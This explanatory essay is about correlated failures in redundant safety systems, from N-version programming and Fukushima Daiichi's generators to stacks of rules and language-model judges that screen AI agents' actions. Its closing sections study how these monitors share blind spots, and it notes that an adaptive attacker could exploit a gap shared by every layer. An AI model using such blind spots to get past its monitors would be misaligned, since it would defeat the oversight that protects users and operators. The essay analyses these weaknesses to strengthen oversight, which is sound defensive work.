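Almost all of this gain came from failures that were not widely shared, which make up about 230 of an average program's 387 failures. Voting removed nearly all of them. The other 157 failures occurred on the 419 shared inputs, and voting reduced them only to 131. A larger vote would have done better on the shared inputs, because their difficulty is below 0.5. All 48 programs voting together would have got them right by 30 votes to 18.

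All these results come from one small specification, with one program for each combination of model and language. Another set of runs could easily produce a different number of programs with the circle fault. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines the same question across 224 problems, twelve models and five languages, and likewise treats correlated failure as a limit on what voting can achieve.

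### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Voting also made the students' programs more reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) that a majority vote of three versions failed about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed nearly 500 times less often. Whether a 19-fold improvement is enough depends on what else the same money could have bought.

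Hatton had argued in 1997 that it is enough. He reasoned that three teams of ordinary quality cost about as much as one very careful team, whose program would not be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual versions improved, which would make several versions most worthwhile where the most reliability is required.

Littlewood and colleagues accepted that voting helps on average but doubted that its advantage always grows as the individual programs become more reliable. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of the 27 students' programs one at a time. The advantage first fell from 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92. In the NASA data, which covered six operating conditions, the advantage was only about 2 where single versions were most reliable and 12 where they were least reliable. Littlewood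 and colleagues acknowledged that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but they rejected a general rule because the results conflicted.

The difficulty function shows how both trends can arise. Suppose 0.2% of inputs have d = 0.5 and another 40% have d = 0.01. A single version fails on 0.5% of inputs and a majority of three on 0.11%, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 4.5. If better testing removes only the scattered faults on the easier inputs, a single version and a majority both fail on 0.1% of inputs, and voting no longer helps. If better training instead reduces d on the hardest inputs from 0.5 to 0.1, the factor grows to about 24. Whether Hatton's argument holds therefore depends on which faults a better process would remove.

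That information is hardest to get for systems on which lives depend. American aviation rules require the failure of a critical system to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of flight. If a system fails only when two versions of a program both fail, and each version has a one in 100,000 chance of failing per hour, then independence gives a joint failure probability of one in ten billion, a tenth of the limit. A correlation of 0.0001 between their failures raises it to 1.1 in a billion, which exceeds the limit, and detecting so small a correlation would take billions of hours of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence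 are too weak to replace experiments.

The costs in Hatton's comparison have changed since 1997. N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, but language models have made extra versions cheap. This also makes it more practical to compare versions to find faults before anyone relies on the program. A majority vote among three versions fails when two are wrong, but comparing their outputs misses a fault only if all three are wrong in the same way. Of the 13,236 groups of three that include at least one of the 18 programs with the shared failures, 816 consist entirely of such programs. In the rest, the versions would disagree on those 419 inputs, and a developer who investigated could find and correct the fault.

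## Emergency power at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami disabled twelve of the thirteen emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan within minutes. Separately written programs can fail together without an outside event like this, because the same inputs are hard for all of them.

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. If the cooling stops, the fuel eventually melts. Most of the plant's cooling pumps needed electricity, which normally came from the grid. Diesel generators backed up the grid, and batteries powered valves and instruments.

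### Twelve of thirteen generators

The earthquake struck at 14:46 with a magnitude of 9.0, the largest recorded in Japan. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, while Units 4, 5 and 6 were already off for inspection. The shaking brought down transmission towers and cut the plant off from the grid. The emergency generators started automatically and the cooling systems kept working, according to the *Accident Review* by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant.

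The waves arrived between 15:27 and 15:35. The site was about 10 metres above the sea, and Japan's Ministry of the Environment gives a flood height of 14 to 15 metres. The water flooded generators, switchboards and other equipment, and every unit except Unit 6 lost all alternating-current power. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the following days.

A table from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, lists two generators at each of Units 1 to 5 and three at Unit 6. Seawater cooled ten of the thirteen, and air cooled the other three.

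| Generators | Number | Where they stood | What they depended on | After the tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled, Units 1 to 6 | 10 | Basements | Seawater pumps on the shore | All lost |
| Air-cooled, Units 2 and 4 | 2 | Ground floor of the spent-fuel building | Switchgear in the basement below | Both lost |
| Air-cooled, Unit 6 | 1 | A separate building | Switchgear that kept working | Still running |

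The surviving generator was air-cooled, so it needed no seawater, and it stood in its own building on higher ground. Units 5 and 6 were about 13 metres above the sea, and TEPCO reports water less than 1.5 metres deep around them, compared with 1.5 to 5.5 metres around Units 1 to 4. Neither air cooling nor higher ground was enough by itself, since the air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 failed, and Unit 5, on the same higher ground, lost both of its water-cooled generators.

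Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, concluded in 2014 that water probably disconnected one of Unit 1's two generators without touching the generator itself. The water short-circuited contacts in the lower part of a switchboard, which opened the breaker that connected the generator. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Fukushima*, much of the plant's switchgear was on the ground floor of the turbine buildings, while some similar American plants have it higher up.

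The regulator was responding to a parliamentary commission that had questioned whether the tsunami alone stopped the generators. One of the commission's members explains the dispute in an article for CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. The cause matters for prevention, because keeping the water out would not have saved a generator that the earthquake had already disabled.

Fukushima Daini, a second TEPCO plant nearby, had twelve generators. TEPCO's *The Current Statuses of Unit 1-4 Emergency Diesel Generators (D/G)* reports that the tsunami flooded three of them. Another six stayed dry but could not be used because water had reached the power panels or pumps they needed. Only three remained available, and two-thirds of the losses came from flooding of supporting equipment rather than of the generators themselves.

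The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi also had cooling systems that didn't need the generators. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, from the government's investigation, describes a condenser at Unit 1 that worked without a pump, and pumps at other units that ran on the reactor's own steam. The valves and controls of these systems still needed some electricity, which the batteries could supply. At Units 1 and 2, the flood disabled the battery power too, so two very different ways of cooling a reactor failed from the same cause.

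### What the safety analyses had assumed

The operating permit for Unit 1, issued in 1966, assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. Later estimates were higher, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a report by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. In 2002, TEPCO ran 145 simulations using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and got 5.7 metres. In 2009, it repeated the calculation with better maps of the shore and sea floor and got 6.1 metres. The seawater pumps stood only 4 metres above the sea, so TEPCO raised the pumps or their motors.

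The 2002 and 2009 calculations used the same list of places where a large earthquake could start, and the list left out the ocean trench off Fukushima. All 145 simulations shared this omission, so running more would not have revealed it. The close agreement between the two calculations was poor evidence that the list was complete.

In 2008, TEPCO calculated tsunami heights under other assumptions. A government research body had suggested that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. Assuming such an earthquake off Fukushima, TEPCO calculated waves reaching 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, well above the ground floors. A second calculation, based on a model of an earthquake in the year 869, gave about 9 metres, which would have left the main buildings dry but submerged the area where the seawater pumps stood.

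The company asked for a review of the method and set up a working group in 2010, but it added no interim protection against the higher waves. It argued that no earthquake of about magnitude 8 was on record off Fukushima, that other utilities used the same method, and that other institutions did not consider such an earthquake either. In 2007, a disaster council in the Cabinet Office had also rejected the trench scenario, because it was unclear whether one could assume an earthquake where none had happened before. The institutions agreed partly because they relied on the same historical record.

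A trial calculation published in 2006 gave a frequency of between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year for a tsunami above 10 metres. TEPCO did not treat this as the real frequency, and the plant's history was too short to test it. Forty years without such a tsunami rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 7% a year.

The earthquake also made the flood worse by lowering the ground at the plant by about 0.66 metres. It sent out several trains of waves, and some reached Fukushima Daiichi almost in step and reinforced one another. This did not happen at Fukushima Daini, where the tsunami was about 9 metres high, compared with 13 metres at Daiichi.

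Yukiteru Naka, who worked on three of the reactors for General Electric, told The Japan Times (2011) that he and many colleagues had wondered since at least the mid-1980s why the generators and batteries were still in the basements.

A 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider also exceeded its planners' worst case. Sakharov recounts that an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, with a much greater flow than in the maximum credible incident of an earlier risk analysis.

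### The beta factor

The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from causes disabling all its copies at once. If each copy fails with probability q, a common cause disables all of them with probability beta × q, and each copy otherwise fails by itself with probability (1 - beta)q. For k copies,

P(all fail) ≈ ((1 - beta)q)^k + beta q

The first term shrinks quickly as k grows, but the second does not depend on k at all.

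The table uses q = 0.01. The last column uses a beta of 0.83%, a recent estimate for failures to start in pairs of American diesel generators.

| Copies | Independent failures | Beta = 5% | Beta = 0.83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 | 0.00018 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 | 0.000084 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 | 0.000083 |

With a beta of 5%, the second copy makes total failure about 17 times less likely. The third reduces the remaining probability by 15%, and the fourth by less than 0.2%. Even a thousand copies would be only 20 times as reliable as one, because 1/beta is 20. Beyond two or three copies, removing common causes improves reliability far more than adding equipment.

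When failures are rare, beta is also close to rho, the correlation between two copies. In the example with a beta of 5%, rho is 0.0495.

### Six events in fifteen years

Most estimates of beta for nuclear plants come from records of past failures. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, staff search equipment failure records and plant operators' incident reports for cases in which several components failed from the same cause. For equipment without such records, engineers can score a design on a checklist, with points for features such as separation and diversity, and convert the total into a beta. The result depends on someone's judgement of how much each feature helps.

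Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, estimated beta for diesel generators at American plants from the years 2006 to 2020.

| Type of failure | Common-cause events | Beta for a pair | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | 1 | 0.83% | 0.09% to 2.2% |
| Fails when it takes up its load | 2 | 0.56% | 0.007% to 2.0% |
| Stops while running | 3 | 1.38% | 0.22% to 3.3% |

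For failures to start, the records contain about 153 separate failures and one in which a pair failed together. These records alone would give a beta of 1/154, or 0.65%. Ma and Kvarfordt combined them with a prior, a starting estimate based on many kinds of equipment. The prior is equivalent to 0.47 paired failures among about 23 failures, so the combined beta is (0.47 + 1)/(23 + 154), or 0.83%.

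The prior matters more for failures under load. One of the two events disabled two of four generators, so a randomly chosen pair had a one-in-six chance of being the two that failed. In the other event, one generator was slightly degraded. Together, the events count as only 0.17 paired failures. The data alone would give a beta of 0.18%, and the prior triples it.

The way plants test their generators adds uncertainty. American plants usually test them one at a time, so a fault shared by two generators can show up in either test, while a fault in only one can show up only in that generator's test. Records from such tests overstate the proportion of shared faults in a real emergency, when all the generators have to start together, unless the formula corrects for this. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) found that the estimate for failures to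 start ranges from 0.57% to 1.45%, depending on what the analyst assumes about testing.

Degonish also lists the causes of the six events: an inadequate procedure, poor maintenance, a design error, a manufacturing error and two faults inside the machines. Only two disabled every generator in the group. Flooding caused none of the six, so a beta of about 1% gives almost no information about what a tsunami would do.

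The chance that equipment fails together can be much higher when its surroundings cause the failure. Moving screens, for example, filter debris from cooling water. Ma and Kvarfordt estimate that when extreme conditions block one screen of a pair, there is a 15% chance that both are blocked.

The estimates are becoming harder to make as plants become safer. The American database contains 164 common-cause events of all kinds from 1997 to 2001, 25 of which disabled a whole group, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, 2 of which did. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, warn that meaningful estimates may soon require a new method. In the meantime, they recommend a separate prior for each kind of equipment. The prior for generators is 40% to 70% lower than the general one, so estimates of their beta may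 fall even without new evidence about them.

A longer record would help only if the old events were still relevant to present plants. Operators usually correct the cause of a serious failure, so data from before the correction may overstate the danger. But if analysts discard the old data, they may have too few events left for a useful estimate. With or without the old data, the record may not include the rarest causes, such as a very large tsunami.

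The database also covers only a narrow range of joint failures. According to the NRC, the US regulator, analysts usually group only components that do the same job within one system, because the data are organised that way. Some models extend the group to generators at neighbouring reactors. Ma and colleagues report a concern that this exaggerates the risk, since equipment at different reactors probably has less in common. That may be true of maintenance errors and faulty parts, but the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled generators, switchboards, batteries and pumps at several reactors. To include such an event, an analyst has to model the flood and work out which equipment it would reach.

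### When only some of the copies fail

In the beta-factor model, a common cause disables every copy, but most actual common-cause events affect only some of them. Two refinements account for these partial failures.

The multiple Greek letter model adds a probability for each further copy. Beta becomes the probability that a failure involves at least one other copy, gamma the probability that a failure involving two copies also involves a third, and delta the probability that a failure involving three also involves a fourth. For failures to start in a group of three generators, Ma and Kvarfordt estimate a beta of 0.73% and a gamma of 36.5%. If each generator has a 1% chance of failing to start, the chance that all three fail is about 28 in a million. The simple beta model, which in effect sets gamma to 100%, gives about 74 in a million.

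The alpha-factor model describes the same information in terms of events. If n_k is the number of events in which exactly k copies failed, then

alpha_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + ... + n_m)

where m is the number of copies in the group. This is easier to estimate from a database, which records events. For the three generators, 99.27% of events involve one machine, 0.47% involve two and 0.27% involve all three.

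Analysts can also calculate these fractions separately for each type of cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an alpha_2 of 1.07% overall but 3.47% when the cause is environmental. The separate figures help an inspector who knows why one pump failed to estimate how likely it is that another has the same problem. But dividing the events by cause leaves even fewer for each estimate, and Ma and colleagues currently prefer the estimates by type of equipment.

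### Which remedies would have mattered

Physical separation protects against causes confined to one place, such as a fire or a burst pipe. The generators at Fukushima Daiichi were already in several buildings, but most were in basements that the same wave could flood. Separation by height would have helped much more, but raising the generators alone would not have been enough, since they also needed switchgear and, in most cases, seawater pumps. A watertight room enclosing all of this equipment could have served the same purpose.

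Another company, which ran the neighbouring plant at Tokai Daini, had focused on one such dependency. After a new local government scenario raised the expected wave height there, the company decided to build a 7-metre wall to protect the pump room for the plant's emergency cooling water.

Using different technologies protects against a fault in one design. An engine from a second manufacturer would not have had the same faulty part, which could have prevented some of the American events, but it would have stopped just as quickly under water. Different cooling was more relevant at Fukushima, because an air-cooled generator keeps running when the seawater pumps fail. It helped only at Unit 6, where the equipment between the generator and the reactor also kept working. Batteries and steam-driven pumps were another form of diversity, and the pumps would have been more useful if the batteries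 had been above the water.

Staggered maintenance protects against human error. A crew that services two generators on the same day can make the same mistake on both. If it services and tests one, then waits some weeks to service the second, the test may reveal the mistake before anyone repeats it. Staggered tests also reveal shared faults sooner. If a plant tests each of two generators once a month, a fault in both can go unnoticed for a month when the tests fall on the same day, but for at most two weeks when they are two weeks apart. American rules also require plants to check the second generator within 24 hours when the first one fails. These measures address the procedure and maintenance errors behind two of the six American events, but they would not have helped against the tsunami.

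The American records suggest that routine measures would prevent more common-cause failures than diversity would. Ma and Kvarfordt report which defence could have prevented each event. Changes to maintenance rank first, both for all events and for those that disabled a whole group. Diversity ranks fourth for all events and third for those that disabled a whole group. However, these rankings count events of very different severity, and physical barriers rank near the bottom of both lists even though Fukushima Daiichi lacked a barrier against water. The right remedy therefore depends on whether an engineer wants to prevent the most frequent common causes or the most destructive ones.

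### Digital control systems

Common causes are a particular concern when plants replace older controls with digital ones. Redundant controllers may run the same software, and one controller may operate equipment that used to have separate controls.

Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of common-cause failure in digital systems. In an internal one, redundant parts of one digital system fail together, for example because they run the same faulty program. In an external one, a single digital failure disables several pieces of equipment, possibly in different safety systems. Regulators' requirements for redundant and diverse digital systems mainly address the external kind. Ma and colleagues argue that a beta or alpha factor is the wrong way to model it. If one controller operates two pumps, the analyst can see the connection in the design and should include it explicitly in the risk model.

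A factor would make sense for internal failures, but the data are lacking. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US regulator asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could supply estimates for digital equipment. The study was still unfinished in July 2026.

One objection to diversity is that it makes a plant more complicated. Two kinds of controller or generator need two sets of spare parts, procedures and training courses, and staff have less practice with each. The connections between them can also introduce new faults. The objection is serious because human error is already the second most common cause in the American database.

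Diversity can reduce the risk of joint failure even when the replacement generator is less reliable, if it removes enough common causes. For example, two identical generators with q = 0.01 and a beta of 5% have a probability of 0.00059 of both failing. Replacing one with an unfamiliar model that fails twice as often lowers that probability to 0.00025 if the change removes nine-tenths of the common causes, but raises it to 0.00069 if it removes none.

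The objection therefore holds when diversity leaves the main common cause of failure in place. The air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 added a second type of machine to maintain, but the switchgear they needed was still in the basement.

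## Rules and language-model judges stacked to check an agent's actions

Developers of AI agents, like the operators of a nuclear plant, can add more protection of the same kind or of a different kind. An agent with tools can delete a company's database or publish a password with a single bad command, so many developers place checks between the agent and its tools. A layer of fixed rules searches the text of each proposed action for dangerous patterns. One or more other language models, called judges, read the action and decide whether to allow it. The usual estimate of the chance that every layer misses a dangerous action is the product of the layers' miss rates.

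*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this product on 1,119 actions with known correct verdicts. The checks should have blocked 560 of them. The rule layer had 174 text patterns, and the four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The judges received each action's tool, content and parameters, but not its human-written description, because more than a fifth of the descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that gave away the answer.

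The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%), and Opus missed 59 (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would miss about eight actions (1.4%). Both missed seven. Haiku also missed 59 actions, so if its misses were independent of Opus's, both judges would miss about six (1.1%). Both missed 29 (5.2%), nearly five times as many. The correlation between the two judges' misses is 0.43.

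### Counting independent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. The calculation starts from g, the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. (For two layers, g is the square root of their product.) If n independent layers each missed a fraction g of dangerous actions, they would all miss together with probability g^n. Setting g^n equal to the observed joint miss rate and taking logarithms gives

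number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052. Together they protect as well as ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3, independent judges.

The number has a lower bound that is often above 1. Two layers can never miss more actions together than the better one misses alone. If everything that gets past the better layer also gets past the other, the joint miss rate equals the better layer's own rate, and the formula gives

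minimum = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

This minimum is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates, and it rises as the rates move apart. Suppose one layer misses 5% of dangerous actions and another misses 50%, including every action the first one misses. The second layer adds nothing, yet the formula gives a count of 1.62 layers. A count therefore has to be compared with the minimum for those miss rates. The beta factor for diesel generators avoids this problem because it assumes identical copies, but it would not suit a stack of different layers.

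The table compares the predicted and actual joint misses for all ten pairs. GPT-5.5 missed 8 actions by itself and Sonnet missed 95.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Number of layers | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.36 |
| Rules and Haiku | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 | 1.06 |
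| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 1.4 | 5 | 1.57 | 1.41 |

The rules paired with one judge count as 1.80 to 2.13 independent layers, and two judges count as 1.21 to 1.57. A count above 2 means the pair missed fewer actions together than independence predicts. The correlation is statistically significant for all six pairs of judges but for none of the pairs that include the rules. Some of these counts rest on very few actions. The rules and GPT-5.5 missed only two actions together, so their count could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.5.

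### What one more layer catches

Sonnet caught three of the 29 actions that both Haiku and Opus missed. If its misses had been independent of theirs, it would have caught about 24. Of the 26 actions that got past all three Claude models, the rules caught 22 and GPT-5.5 caught 21, though for 8 of those 21 it only asked for a human to review the action.

A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to how many dangerous actions it will catch that the other layers miss. When Yang gave the rule layer extra patterns for cloud services, its miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new patterns caught no action that three or more judges had missed. Almost all of the gain came from 17 actions that all four judges had already caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet it caught two of the 26 that got past the Claude models.

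Extra layers can also cause more false alarms. The stack blocks a harmless action if any one layer flags it, so the probability of a false alarm follows the formula for at least one occurrence. Correlation reduces this probability, because judges that flag the same harmless actions cause fewer interruptions in total than judges that flag different ones.

### Rules that miss half of the unfamiliar actions

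The rules had a low miss rate only on familiar material. Yang's actions came from three collections. Developers had tuned the rules on the first and added new rules whenever the second exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two collections. The third collection covered cloud accounts, databases, software supply chains and similar subjects that the rules were not written for, and the rules missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions, or 53%.

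Rules that miss 53% of dangerous actions would add little to a judge even if their misses were independent of the judge's, because they would let through about half of what the judge misses. With a judge that misses 10.5%, the two together would miss 5.6%, slightly more than the 5.2% for Haiku and Opus, whose misses are strongly correlated. The effective number of layers would be close to 2 for the judge and rules but 1.3 for Haiku and Opus, so this number cannot replace the joint miss rate.

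The judges did well on the third collection. Yang's correlations imply that each missed between one and four of the 87 dangerous actions, for a total of nine misses. The rules caught only two of the nine.

This contrast also helps to explain why the share of actions missed by both the rules and Opus was so close to the predicted 1.4% overall. The rules did worst on the collection where the judges did best, which lowers the correlation between their misses, as negative covariance does in Littlewood and Miller's model. If misses were independent within each collection, the rules and Opus would have missed about four actions together, compared with the eight predicted from their overall miss rates. They missed seven. The other three judges also missed more actions together with the rules than the within-collection calculation predicts, although the numbers are small enough for chance to explain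 the difference. A company whose agents mostly do one kind of work should therefore not expect joint misses to match the prediction from overall miss rates so closely.

### Undetected correlation and proven independence

Yang also tested whether the rules and the judges were close enough to independent. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules caught. The ratio is 1 if the misses are independent. Yang decided in advance that a pair would pass only if the data confined the ratio to between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. Three had too few actions missed by both to pass even if the observed ratio had been exactly 1. The 90% interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.

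A second test required only that the correlation be below 0.3. All four pairs passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses clearly coincide. Yang had included pairs of judges to check the test, and rejected it because this pair passed. The study found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but it did not show that there is none.

All three collections came from the project that produced the rules, so Yang added 558 risky shell-command snippets from another team. If a request for human review counts as a miss, the rules missed 77% of these snippets and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairs of the rules and a judge were a little less than halfway from the minimum number of layers to full independence, while pairs of judges were 11% to 19% of the way. A judge was still better paired with the rules than with another judge, but the rules and the judges were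 no longer close to independent.

How requests for review are counted also affects the main results. GPT-5.5 asked for review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other layer. The table counts these requests as catches. If they count as misses instead, GPT-5.5's miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%, and it goes from by far the best judge to an ordinary one. All three Claude models then miss the same 32 actions, of which the rules catch 28 and GPT-5.5 only 13.

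Yang reports that this choice reversed five conclusions, although some changed only in degree. For example, GPT-5.5's apparent advantage as a partner from a different company shrinks by half. The difference between rules and judges remains under either method. When requests for review count as misses, pairs that include the rules are worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers, and pairs of judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44. The right method depends on whether people are available to answer the requests, which the study had no data on.

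This difference also remained when the judges changed. While Yang was collecting verdicts, the service answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8, usually without notice. Yang repeated the collection with fixed versions of the three Claude models. Individual miss rates changed a great deal. For example, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 5 had missed 95. But pairs of judges still missed many of the same actions, which a judge paired with the rules did not.

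The most important limit is that nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, and one who looks for a gap shared by every layer can make the average joint miss rate irrelevant.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

In Yang's test, using judges from different companies did little to make their errors less alike. Yang tried a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, carefully recording which version answered. Paired with each of the other four judges, it gave between 1.31 and 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for two Claude models.

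*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in much larger comparisons, using the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard of mostly open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

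This measures whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, while the correlation between misses depends on how often both are wrong. The distinction disappears for judges that only allow or block an action, because the only way they can miss a bad action is to allow it.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. This makes stacking less effective, because the judges with the lowest miss rates are also the most likely to share their misses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern among judges. The errors of its ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the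 most accurate models, including those from different companies.

Recent models still share errors. *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of how well models classify passages from financial documents, compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each got 35 of 483 passages wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three, but they shared 27, a correlation of 0.75. Some of the passages may be ambiguous, in which case two sensible readers could both disagree with the official answer. There were only two passages that all 44 models in the test got wrong.

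Adding more judges brings rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, a standard formula from survey sampling gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Adding more judges with a correlation of 0.39 can never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two related sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

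Similar errors also affect how one model grades another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. They then had nine judges grade the written answers of other models without access to the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for the models' real accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67% correct. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the mistake as right, so it is least reliable on exactly the errors it most needs to catch.

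Kim and colleagues also simulated a case in which correlation lowers the chance of at least one success. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, an applicant would have a 0.75^20, or 0.3%, chance of getting no interview from 20 firms, but about 20% of applicants got none. Twenty applications therefore gave an applicant about the same chance of at least one interview as six independent ones. Shared errors don't explain all of this, since even perfectly accurate models would all rank unsuitable applicants low.

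### Hard questions and shared flaws

Two language models can be wrong on the same questions because the questions are hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because the language models share a flaw. The cause doesn't change the stack's joint miss rate, but it may change the remedy. Adding a judge from another family of models will help if the flaw is confined to one family, but not if every language model finds the same actions hard to assess.

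Yang tried to separate the two by scoring each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair missed it. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% of the judges' excess joint misses. Adding the rules to the score lowered this to 32%, because the actions that rules miss are not the ones that judges find hard. With requests for review counted as misses, the shares were 62% and 48%. Because the result depends so much on the method, Yang considers the true share impossible to determine from these data.

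*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) explains why this problem is so hard to solve. Using the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, Jo, Garg and Raghavan fitted a model in which every question has a difficulty and every language model has an ability. After they accounted for both, most of the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Taken alone, this result suggests that the language models rarely have anything in common beyond finding the same questions hard.

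But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own errors. If all the models share a flaw, the questions that trigger it look hard, and the adjustment removes evidence of the flaw. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, almost no correlation remained after the adjustment. As they added models from other companies, which could answer some of the supposedly hard questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The researchers also prove that for any pattern of joint errors, a flexible enough description of the questions will make the models look independent.

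The Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider variety of models, did show evidence of shared flaws. Its models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families more closely than they matched any difference in subject knowledge.

To avoid the circularity, Kohli measured each question's difficulty by how much the hundred people who had labelled it disagreed. This measure explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Finer categories of difficulty explained more, but left at least 66% of the gap unexplained on every set of questions. The judges therefore often fail together on questions that people do not find especially contentious. They also share a bias towards answering "contradiction", which made up about half of their wrong answers when all nine were wrong but was the correct answer to only a sixth of all the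 questions.

Goel and colleagues found that the errors of 130 models became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions than on easy ones, and concluded that difficulty was not the main reason for the trend. This does not contradict Jo and colleagues' result, because they examined how much correlation remains after adjusting for difficulty, not why correlation rises with capability.

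*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) is an unreviewed study on the website Future Shock that lists a bot as co-author. It reports that the typical similarity between models fell from 0.498 to a leftover correlation of -0.018 after an adjustment for difficulty. These two figures are on different scales, and only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough answers in common to compare. A smaller test with ten models and new questions left a small positive dependence of 0.068. The first result has the same weakness as other adjustments based on the models' own errors, so it would need independent confirmation even if the calculations are sound.

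The format of a test can also create correlation between models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which came from one small model. Multiple-choice tests could exaggerate agreement between models if several of them tend to guess the same letter.

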